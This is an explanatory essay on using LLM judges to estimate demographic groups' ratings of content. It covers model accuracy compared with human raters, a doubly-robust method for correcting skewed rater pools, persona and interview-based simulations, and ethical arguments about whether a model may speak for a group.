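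One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but the true figure was 89%. One non-binary person's label would have been a better estimate on average, with an expected squared error of 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.10, compared with 0.47² = 0.22 for the model.

Reasoning generally lowered the models' estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on whether the original estimate was too high or too low. Non-binary people found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated 79%, and reasoning brought it closer to the actual figure. Qwen3 32B estimated 61% and GPT-5.4 nano 59% without reasoning, and reasoning moved both further away.

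A moderate amount of reasoning may still help a model distinguish groups. GPT-5.1's correlation for the differences between women and men was 0.343 at medium reasoning effort but 0.199 at high effort. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* found that training models to reason usually improved their performance but made them worse at predicting how much raters disagree. Developers should therefore test a model's percentages with reasoning on and off, since the more capable setting may be less accurate.

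### How many people a current model is worth

Newer models have done better than the equivalent of three to five people, though mostly on opinion polls. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided the average variance of one person's answer by a model's mean squared error, the same calculation that gave about six labels in the example above. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) earlier proposed a different way to express a model's accuracy as a number of people.

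On 250 poll questions asked after the models were trained, 16 models estimated the average answer about as well as a sample of 7 to 49 respondents would, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 did best. The test closest to LLM judging used 130 prompts, each with four possible responses that people had compared. Twelve models estimated people's preferences about as well as 5 to 14 human raters would. This test did not separate raters by race or gender.

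Running a model twice or combining different models improved accuracy only slightly. Errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, so averaging the runs improved accuracy by only 1 to 3%. On older surveys, all 16 models combined were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right about a group.

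A model whose estimates are, on average, as accurate as those from 23 respondents can also be less accurate than that on some questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. If a judge's largest errors are on comments about race, it could have good average accuracy but be unreliable on the comments where the groups' views matter most.

The polls also show that a model may add little when groups mostly agree. Without help, the best model's estimates for men and women were as accurate as averaging the answers of 34 people from the group. Using the poll's overall result as the estimate for both was as accurate as averaging the answers of 179, because men and women answered similarly.

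The model could predict some of the differences between groups. When Bang and colleagues put the real overall result in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for 20 demographic and political groups were as accurate, on average, as asking 163 members of the group. The figure was 103 for Black respondents and 118 for Hispanic respondents. Using the overall result alone as the estimate for each group was only as accurate as asking 15 members, on average. The model needed real people's answers to do this well, and the test used political polls, where differences between groups may be easier to predict than on individual offensive comments.

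### What an accurate average leaves out

Amin and colleagues give a good answer to the claim that a model must share a group's experience to estimate the group's ratings, and a partial answer to the charge of misportrayal. A model that had learned about women mainly from outsiders who misjudge them should give biased estimates of women's ratings, but the best models' estimates still had lower total error than one woman's label.

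The evidence is weaker for race, because Amin and colleagues compared models with individual people's labels only for gender groups. A model's estimate could well be closer to Black raters' average view than a single Black rater's label is, but a developer would need to check this against a large panel of Black raters.

Their argument concerns means, so it doesn't address the criticism that models flatten disagreement within a group. For a yes-or-no label, however, the mean determines the distribution. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, 70% don't. A developer can therefore preserve that disagreement by keeping the percentage instead of converting it to "not toxic", which hides the 30%. On a five-point scale, the percentage doesn't determine the distribution, because the 30% could all have chosen "toxic" or all have chosen "very toxic".

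Separate averages also can't show whether the same people object each time. Suppose 30% of Black women find each of two comments toxic. If the same women object to both, 70% of the group object to neither, but if no woman objects to both, only 40% object to neither. A model could estimate both averages perfectly without distinguishing these cases or giving any of the women's reasons.

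## Correcting a judge with ratings from real people

Ratings from real people can show how large an LLM judge's bias is. Running the judge more often doesn't remove that bias. A developer can have the judge rate many items, ask people to rate some of them, and adjust the judge's average by the errors found. This works only if the errors on the items people rated are typical of the judge's errors for the population the developer wants to represent. Most pools of raters are skewed, so the adjustment has to account for who the raters are.

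### Choosing a target population

Suppose everyone belongs to group A or group B. Members of group A approve of 90% of a chatbot's answers, and members of group B approve of 60%. A developer recruits 80% of the raters from group A and 20% from group B. The chatbot's average score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

If the two groups are equally large in the population, the true score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The score is too high because group A supplied too many of the ratings, even if every rater was careful and sincere. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same way would again give about 0.84.

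But 0.84 is wrong only for that population. The same opinions give a different correct score for each target:

| Target population | Share of group B | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| People like the recruited raters | 20% | 0.84 |
| A country where group B is a small minority | 14% | 0.86 |
| Users split evenly between the groups | 50% | 0.75 |
| Members of group B | 100% | 0.60 |

A developer therefore has to name the target population before calling a score representative. A score can be accurate for a whole country and still be a poor measure of a minority's views. In the second row, group B's approval could fall from 60% to 30% and the score would drop by only about 0.04. To find out whether Black users approve of a chatbot, a developer needs a separate estimate for Black users, even if the overall sample matches the country.

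### Predicting ratings and reweighting the errors

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method for estimating a target population's average from a skewed pool of raters. It combines their ratings with "persona ratings", which come from a judge given demographic profiles. The method assumes that the persona ratings are imperfect, and it also allows for raters who skip items or drop out. It works as follows:

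1. Collect human ratings from the available pool. Also draw a sample of raters' traits and items from the target population, where nobody has rated anything yet.
2. Have the judge produce persona ratings for both samples.
3. Train a second model on the human ratings. It predicts a person's rating from the person's traits, the item and the persona rating.
4. Average this model's predictions over the target sample.
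5. For each human rating, calculate the error by subtracting the prediction from the rating.
6. Give each error a weight, so that combinations of raters and items that are too rare among the completed ratings count for more.
7. Add the weighted average of the errors to the average prediction.

As a formula, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ μ̂ + (1/N_s) Σ α̂ (Y − μ̂).

The first sum runs over the N_t cases in the target sample, and the second over the N_s cases in the rater pool. Y is a human rating, μ̂ is the prediction and α̂ is the weight. A completed rating has a weight of ω/π, and a skipped rating has a weight of zero. Here ω is the share of that kind of rater and item in the target population divided by its share in the pool, and π is the probability that such a rater completes the rating. The developer fits the predictions and weights on one part of the data and applies them to another,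 because testing a model on its own training data understates its errors.

In the example, suppose everyone completes the ratings and the model predicts approval of 0.88 for group A and 0.75 for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Real approval | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Predicted approval | 0.88 | 0.75 |
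| Error | +0.02 | −0.15 |

The predictions average (0.88 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.815 over the target population. The weighted errors add up to 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−0.15) = 0.01 − 0.075 = −0.065. The corrected score is 0.815 − 0.065 = 0.75, which is the true score.

Without the weights, the average error would be only −0.014 and the score would be 0.801, because most of the rated cases come from group A, where the model's errors were small. Earlier methods for combining human ratings with a model's predictions have this problem because they assume the rated cases are a random sample of the target population.

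In this simple case, the developer could have ignored the judge and reweighted the human ratings directly. A judge is more useful when each group has few ratings, because good predictions explain some of the differences between items, so the judge's errors vary less than the ratings do. On conversations from DICES, GPT-5's persona ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings, so they can explain about 18% of the variation (0.43²). In a simple correction that uses these as its only predictions, 100 human ratings would be about as informative as 123 without the judge. With GPT-4o mini, whose correlation was 0.23, they would be about as informative as 106.

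### Which of two conditions must hold

The method is called doubly robust because it gives a valid estimate if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. The table shows a test of this on the example, using wrong weights that count every error equally.

| Predictions for A and B | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (right) | wrong | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
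| 0.50 and 0.50 (wrong) | right | 0.50 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.88 and 0.75 (wrong) | wrong | 0.815 | −0.014 | 0.801 |

The weights need to be right only if the predictions have systematic errors. In that case, with the right weights, the measured errors can be used to fully correct the predictions, even useless ones.

In practice, the predictions and the weights both contain errors. The exact condition is that the product of these errors must shrink faster than 1/√N_t as the samples grow, so each error can shrink fairly slowly.

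Suppose group B is weighted as 40% of the population instead of 50%. The correction is then 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.15 = −0.048, and the score is 0.767, which is 0.017 too high. Using the same wrong weights on the human ratings alone would give 0.78, and the predictions alone gave 0.815. Halving the errors in both the weights and the predictions would reduce the remaining bias to a quarter of its size.

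The condition applies to the trained predictions, not to the persona ratings. Good persona ratings make accurate predictions easier to achieve, but poor ones don't invalidate the method.

However, Guerdan and colleagues assume that people in the pool and people in the target population who have the same recorded traits would give an item the same rating on average. Recording only race and gender may not be enough to make this true. In the ratings of anti-Black posts, beliefs about racism predicted scores much better than race did. If Black crowdworkers hold different beliefs from Black people in general, and the data record only race, then the predictions and the weights will both be wrong.

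The method also assumes that people who skip an item would have rated it like people with the same traits who completed it. If the Black raters most upset by a comment skip it, giving more weight to the other Black raters won't recover the missing opinions.

### Tests on simulated rater pools

Guerdan and colleagues checked the method on data with a known true average: one fully synthetic dataset, 1,000 conversations from PRISM, and 300 conversations from DICES with 25 human ratings each. They then made the data unrepresentative by changing the mix of conversations and raters and removing some ratings. They took the target mix of raters from US census figures.

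The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average. With a valid method, this should happen about 95% of the time. The last column gives the average error on DICES, where people rated harm from 1 to 4.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES | Error on DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Average of persona ratings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.34 |
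| RePPI (combines both, assumes a random sample) | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.02 |

The doubly robust method clearly did best, but its intervals on DICES were too narrow on average, with 86% coverage instead of 95%. This average includes difficult conditions, where the pools were severely skewed or the persona ratings were poor.

The results depend heavily on how the weights are estimated. One version of the method estimated ω and π separately and divided one by the other, which can produce extreme weights when the inputs are text. That version's intervals contained the true average on DICES only 32% of the time. The version in the table estimated the ratio directly.

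Only the DICES tests used ratings from real people. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the ratings that were treated as human. The researchers made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings they treated as human, so the error of 0.34 partly reflects how much bias they added. They repeated the DICES test with persona ratings from four real models, and the doubly robust intervals again contained the true average much more often than RePPI's. All these tests estimated one average for the whole target population, so they don't show how well the method would estimate Black women's average rating, which would be based on far fewer people.

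### Groups with few raters or none

Large weights make an estimate less precise. In the example, 100 ratings weighted to represent two equal groups are about as informative as 64 from a balanced pool, if ratings vary equally in both groups. With 95 raters from group A and five from group B, each rating from group B has a weight of 10, and the 100 ratings are about as informative as 19 from a balanced pool. One unusual person in group B could then change the score noticeably.

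If group B has no raters, its weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. The guarantee no longer applies, because it requires every kind of rater and item in the target population to have some chance of appearing among the human ratings.

The correction can still be calculated with only group A's ratings. The measured error is +0.02 and its weight is 0.5, so the correction is +0.01. This moves the score from 0.815 to 0.825, further from the true 0.75. We can't tell from the data that the prediction for group B is 0.15 too high. From the human ratings alone, we know only that the true score lies between 0.45, if nobody in group B approves of anything, and 0.95, if everyone in group B approves of everything.

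Merging small groups into a single "non-White" category can make the correction wrong for some of them, because these groups can differ from White raters in opposite directions, as they did in POPQUORN. If the merged category has few Black raters, the correction for Black people would come mainly from errors measured on other groups. It is better to recruit some raters from every group the score is meant to cover, or to exclude a group from the stated target population if nobody from it has rated anything.

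### Simulating individual raters

A developer could instead give the judge examples of one person's earlier ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that these are more informative than demographics. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 32 trained raters and 4,200 judgements. For each pair of chatbot answers, a rater chose the more helpful or more harmless one, or stayed neutral.

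The raters also watched replays of their work and explained their choices aloud. The researchers gave four models up to eight examples of a rater's judgements, with or without these explanations and a record of the rater's clicks and reading times. The models then predicted the rater's choices on 60 other pairs.

| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
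| Examples only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Examples with clicks and reading times | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Examples with the rater's reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The best result on harmlessness came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples and the rater's reasons, which raised its accuracy by 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 58.1%. The same set-up raised accuracy on helpfulness by 5.8 points. But across all 64 combinations of model, examples and other information that the researchers tried, the average gain was only 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 points on helpfulness.

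Some of the benefit depended on using examples from the rater being simulated. With a different rater's examples, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. Even so, the simulations were not significantly better than always guessing each rater's most common label.

People who often disagreed with the other raters were harder to simulate. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that rater's choice only 36 to 37% of the time, barely better than the 33% from guessing among three options. This could be a problem for underrepresented groups. If a Black rater often disagrees with a mostly White panel, the majority label already misses that rater's view, and the simulation will probably be least accurate for that rater as well.

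Better simulations of individuals wouldn't fix a skewed pool either. If 80% of the simulated people belong to group A, their average rating needs the same reweighting as the average rating from the real people they simulate.

### Agents built from long interviews

An interview can reveal much more about a person's life than a few earlier ratings. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They put each transcript into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

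The 2024 results came from GPT-4o and appeared to show that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial groups. In 2026, the researchers rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, a gap is the difference in accuracy between the groups predicted most and least accurately.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Gap by race (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
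| Demographics, including political views | 60.4% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

With the newer model, interviews widened the racial gap by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.9). But the gap by political ideology shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points when the agents had both interviews and survey answers.

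Interviews made the agents more accurate for every racial group, even though the gap between groups widened. Average accuracy rose by 9 points, and no group's accuracy can differ from the average by more than the gap, so every group must have gained at least 3.5 points. The agents given only demographics had a small gap, but their accuracy was low for every group. Agents that predicted people's answers as well as people repeated them two weeks later would still show a gap of 3.7 points, because people's consistency differed by that much between racial groups.

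Using interviews and survey answers together also reduced flattening, raising the spread of the agents' answers from 70% to 87% of the participants' spread. It reduced stereotyping too, since these agents agreed with the actual person more often than with an agent given only that person's demographics and politics.

Part of each interview provided much of the benefit. Accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed. It was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries, so most of the gain came from the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

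Later work on "digital twins", simulations of specific people, has found similar results. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), fuller profiles helped GPT-5 mini predict people's ratings in marketing tasks more accurately. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins built from extensive personal data tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps by education and income when agents had interviews and survey answers than when they had only demographics, though some gaps remained. Three of these researchers have since founded a company that sells such simulations, but the study's design, data collection and first analyses came earlier.

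The main limitation is that answering a survey is a different task from judging. The survey covered people's backgrounds and attitudes, and people had directly given the answers to about one in ten questions in their interviews. An interview about someone's life may reveal less about how offensive that person would find a particular comment. Richer information didn't help the agents predict choices in games with real money, so the gains on surveys may not carry over to every task.

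### Calibrating a judge or substituting it for people

A developer with more accurate agents might be tempted to stop collecting human ratings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* distinguishes two ways to use a model's answers in research. With substitution, researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use the model alone in related settings. With calibration, they keep collecting some human data and use it to adjust the model's answers. The doubly robust method is a form of calibration designed for skewed pools of raters.

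Even when a model's ratings closely match people's, replacing people's ratings with the model's requires two further conditions. First, the questions used to test the model must not have been in its training data, or its performance on them may not carry over to new questions. Second, the model's errors must not distort what the researchers want to estimate. Suppose two groups of equal size have true approval rates of 0.90 and 0.60. A model that predicts 0.85 and 0.65 gets the overall average of 0.75 right, but shrinks the difference between the groups from 0.30 to 0.20.

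Even highly accurate labels can produce a biased estimate. In one simulation that the paper cites, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To confirm that a model's errors are harmless, researchers would need the human answers the model was supposed to replace.

The risk may be greater for research on race and gender. The paper also cites a study that tested whether models could reproduce the results of published psychology and management experiments. The share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

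Calibration relies on assumptions that researchers have to justify, and it may save little money when people's answers vary a lot or the model predicts them poorly.

A judge used alone can still help with exploratory work, such as finding comments on which Black and White raters might disagree. A developer could then send more of those comments to people from both groups. The rated comments would no longer be a random sample, so the developer should record each comment's chance of selection and divide its error by that chance. An error on a comment with a one-in-ten chance would then count five times as much as one on a comment with a one-in-two chance.

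## Whether an accurate model may speak for a group

Suppose a developer had a judge that predicted exactly what share of any group would give each label to any item. If 30% of Black women would call a comment toxic, it would return 30%. It would also correctly predict which comments the same women would object to, and give reasons they would accept as their own. No existing model comes close, but imagining one separates the objections to letting a model speak for a group that greater accuracy would resolve from those that would remain because nobody asked the women.

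Several objections don't apply to a perfectly accurate judge, because they concern problems that would make it inaccurate. Such a judge wouldn't misportray groups or flatten the differences within them. Wang and colleagues worry that training text leaves out the 37% of the world's people who, by their figures, had never been online. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, warns that language models entrench dominant viewpoints while appearing objective.

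Wang and colleagues also object that cheap simulated answers let researchers inflate the statistical power of their studies, and they expect this concern to outlast the technical limitations. They are partly right. With 100,000 simulated answers per group, a difference between 50% and 51% would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. If the judge is perfect, the difference is real, but a researcher could still mistakenly treat it as important when it is tiny.

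*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* similarly distinguishes technical limits, which engineering could remove, from conceptual ones, which it couldn't. A model may produce the same outputs as people without reaching them by the same process. Matching outputs are enough for estimating how many women object to a comment, but not for studying how people come to take offence.

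### Speaking for others

The moral objection that Wang and colleagues raise combines two ideas from philosophy. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A developer who treats a model's output as a group's view speaks for that group.
2. Speaking for a less powerful group can erase its members' voices and reinforce the social hierarchy.
3. Lived experience gives members an authority that outsiders lack, and bypassing it wrongs them.
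4. So replacing members has a moral cost, which the benefits have to outweigh.

The second step draws on Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She gives no single answer but offers four ways to question a particular case.

One of Alcoff's examples is the writer Anne Cameron, who published first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed. Their objection didn't depend on mistakes in the books, since even accurate accounts could have taken readers and publishers away from Native authors.

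Refusing to speak for others has drawbacks too. The German edition of the essay, *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, describes a speaker who declined his assigned topic. He said that, as a white man, he didn't feel able to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and he lectured on architecture instead. The audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed minorities, was disappointed.

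Wang and colleagues take their own examples mainly from disability. Many autistic people want inclusive accommodations and less stigma, but relatives and caretakers who spoke for them often pressed for medical treatment. Some researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who don't move through the world as blind people do. Both examples are good reasons to distrust substitutes, but the harm in each came from misrepresenting the group. Relatives who reported autistic people's preferences perfectly would not have pressed for the wrong thing. Cameron's case better shows what a perfectly accurate judge could still do wrong.

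The first step of the argument holds only for some uses of a judge. A developer who reports that about 30% of Black women would find a comment toxic is predicting what they think, as a polling company might, without speaking for them. The developer starts to speak for them when he or she uses the estimate in place of their own say, for example by announcing that Black women approve of a moderation policy because a model rated it well on their behalf.

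Normally, as Townsend and Lupin explain, the representative, the group and the audience all accept that the representative speaks for the group. Someone can gain this authority informally, by taking on the role without anyone objecting. But silence is a sign of acceptance only if members know about the role and can object. Few Black women will learn that a company has used a model in their name, so their silence doesn't authorise the model to speak for them, even if all its estimates are correct.

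The same is true of most human raters. The philosopher Wendy Salkin studies people who represent a group without being elected. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, includes her example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), she describes people who become representatives despite their protests or without knowing it.

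A lone Black rater of a Reddit comment is in a similar position. No group chose that person, who probably doesn't know that a researcher will use the rating as "the Black rating". A lack of authorisation is therefore a poor reason to prefer ordinary crowdworkers to a perfectly accurate model, but a better reason to prefer a panel whose members the group has chosen and can replace.

### Whether a rating is testimony

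The third step relies on the idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes one form, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition rather than fact.

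In this exchange, the father misses the truth and also wrongs Marge. A developer who uses a perfect judge would learn everything that the raters' answers would have revealed, but could still wrong the raters.

It isn't obvious that raters give testimony. An informant tells somebody something, whereas a felled tree is only a source of information about its age, which anyone can work out by counting its rings. A rater is partly both. A woman who rates a comment 4 out of 5 is reporting her own reaction, and she is the authority on that. But the developer usually treats her rating as a measurement, averages it with other people's and never asks what she meant. If that is disrespectful, it was already disrespectful before a model replaced her.

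People who are never asked also say nothing that a hearer could disbelieve. Fricker discusses such cases in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*. In 1993, a white gang in London murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in front of his friend Duwayne Brooks. Brooks was the chief witness, but the only senior officer who arrived before the ambulance didn't try to find out from him what had happened. Fricker calls this pre-emptive silencing, because prejudice kept the police from asking Brooks what he knew.

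Whether a developer silences raters in this way depends on why it doesn't ask them. The judge is perfectly accurate in all three cases below.

| What the developer does | Reason | Pre-emptive silencing? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the judge in place of all raters | It costs less | No, because every group loses its say equally |
| Asks White raters and simulates Black raters | The developer assumes that Black raters are oversensitive | Yes |
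| Asks whoever signs up and simulates the missing groups | Finding those groups costs more | Not by the developer's own prejudice |

The second developer wrongs Black raters even though the final numbers are exactly right. The third case is harder and probably more common. Fricker points out that power can work without anyone exercising it, as when a group tends not to vote although nobody is keeping its members away. If recruitment sites reach few Black people and developers respond by simulating them, the developers end up collecting judgments from White people while only predicting those of Black people. This would also be an injustice under a broader account of epistemic injustice, which includes any serious interference with people's ability to pass on knowledge.

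A developer who prefers a model's estimate of women's average rating to one woman's guess at that average doesn't doubt what she says about her own reaction. The developer doubts her guess because of measured error, not prejudice. Amin and colleagues suggest that much of the discomfort about LLM raters comes from confusing people's own judgements with estimates of a group's average.

### Questions that depend on having the identity

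Wang and colleagues call a question contingent if a person's social position determines the true answer, such as what it is like to be a Black woman in America. Social position is relevant to political opinions and toxicity ratings but doesn't determine what is true. They conclude that replacing people with language models has more serious moral consequences for contingent questions.

Suppose a perfectly accurate judge model writes "A guard followed me around a shop last week" exactly as often as Black women would. The frequency is correct, so the output could help someone estimate how common the experience is. But every one of these sentences is false as testimony, because no guard followed the model. The output couldn't support a complaint, because there is no shop for a journalist to identify, no guard to investigate and no customer to apologise to.

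Less is lost when a model replaces people in rating toxicity. The statement "30% of Black women would call this comment toxic" can be true no matter who or what produces it, and a developer who wants only the percentage can get it from a perfectly accurate model. Even less is lost when a model rates the politeness of work emails, because race and gender hardly affect those ratings and few people have a stake in the average.

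The stakes depend not only on what people rate but also on how the developer uses the ratings. Fricker argues that citizens aren't politically free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment. A politeness score in a linguistics dataset wrongs nobody, but if an employer uses such scores to discipline staff, an employee whose emails score badly needs an appeals procedure to contest the result. Replacing the model with a panel of crowdworkers wouldn't provide one.

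Even if a model could predict an election's result exactly, cancelling the election would take away people's right to decide. Replacing an opinion poll with an equally accurate prediction would take away very little. Most rating tasks resemble polls, but a few resemble elections because the ratings settle a rule that the group has to live with, such as which jokes about the group a platform will allow.

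### Who sets the questions and controls the judge

A perfect judge answers only the questions it is asked. Suppose a developer asks readers whether a story about a Black woman is offensive, and every Black woman who reads it would answer "no". Some might add that the story is patronising and that the developer should have asked about that. Even a judge that could predict this complaint wouldn't report it if the developer asked only for labels.

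Crockett describes a similar problem in social science, where researchers who rely on automated tools may mistake the questions those tools can address for all the questions worth asking. Crockett is mostly concerned with scientists giving up their own judgement, but the argument applies to raters too. A group that never takes part has little influence on the categories others use to describe its experience. Developers could reduce this loss of influence by interviewing members before writing the rating form, which a perfect judge could then apply.

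Even when a model represents a group accurately, the group has no say in how the model changes. Crockett notes that the outputs of proprietary models change unpredictably as engineers adjust them to meet corporate goals, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data of its GPT models. A judge that is accurate now may therefore become inaccurate later. Crockett recommends open-source models with transparent documentation, which would make such changes visible but wouldn't give the group a say in them.

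Opinions also change, so a developer has to keep asking people to know whether a judge is still accurate. It takes ratings from about 320 women to confirm, to within five percentage points, that 30% of women object to a particular comment. A developer could check a sample of comments instead of all of them, but without any checks, they can only assume that the judge is perfect.

Some critics value participation for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, a 2024 paper by Agnew and colleagues, for the finding that replacing participants with model personas conflicts with values of inclusion. If inclusion means that members of a group take part, making the model more accurate doesn't include them. But the strength of this objection depends on how much influence the participants would have had if a model hadn't replaced them. A rater paid a few cents to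 click one of five options has very little influence, while a member of the panel that writes the policy has much more.

### When substitution may be acceptable

Wang and colleagues accept using a model when human ratings are expensive, when the model only supplements people (as in a pilot study), or when the material could distress human raters.

Distress is a serious reason to use a model, because the people whose ratings of anti-Black posts matter most are the people the posts attack. Suppose a developer has 1,000 posts, and a well-tested judge finds 800 on which nearly all Black raters would agree. Asking raters about only the other 200 would spare them most of the reading, probably including the most blatant abuse. But the raters should decide whether to be spared. Fricker thinks Marge's would-be father-in-law may have meant well when he silenced her, and a developer who excludes Black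 raters for their own good could make the same mistake.

Asking a group's members for ratings can also burden them. In the Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation*, Salkin defines a descriptive representative as someone similarly situated to the people represented, for instance by sharing their characteristics. If only descriptive representatives could rate for a group, members of the smallest groups would have the most work. Collecting 50 ratings for each of 1,000 comments takes 50,000 ratings, which is one per person if 50,000 members are willing to help, but 100 per person if only 500 are.

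Amin and colleagues point out that recruiting members of small or intersectional groups can be slow, expensive or even impossible. If the only alternative is to leave a group out, a model's uncertain estimate may be better than none. But models tend to be less accurate for rare groups, and a developer who can't find members can't check the model against them. The developer should therefore report the estimate as untested and not claim that the group is represented.

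For high-stakes decisions, Amin and colleagues distinguish statistical accuracy from legitimacy. They accept that a direct decision by the people affected may matter more than a more accurate estimate, and they recommend combining models with regular human audits. Developers can use an audit to check whether the judge is still accurate, but it doesn't give the group a say unless members can also change the rule or stop the judge from being used.

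Wang and colleagues cite a related warning from the legal scholar Geddes that as prediction becomes easier, letting people decide for themselves will seem more and more burdensome. Most objections to LLM judges weaken as the models improve, but this concern grows. A company whose LLM judge keeps getting Black women's views wrong has an obvious reason to consult them, but once the judge is nearly always right, the company will consult them only if it thinks they are entitled to a say.
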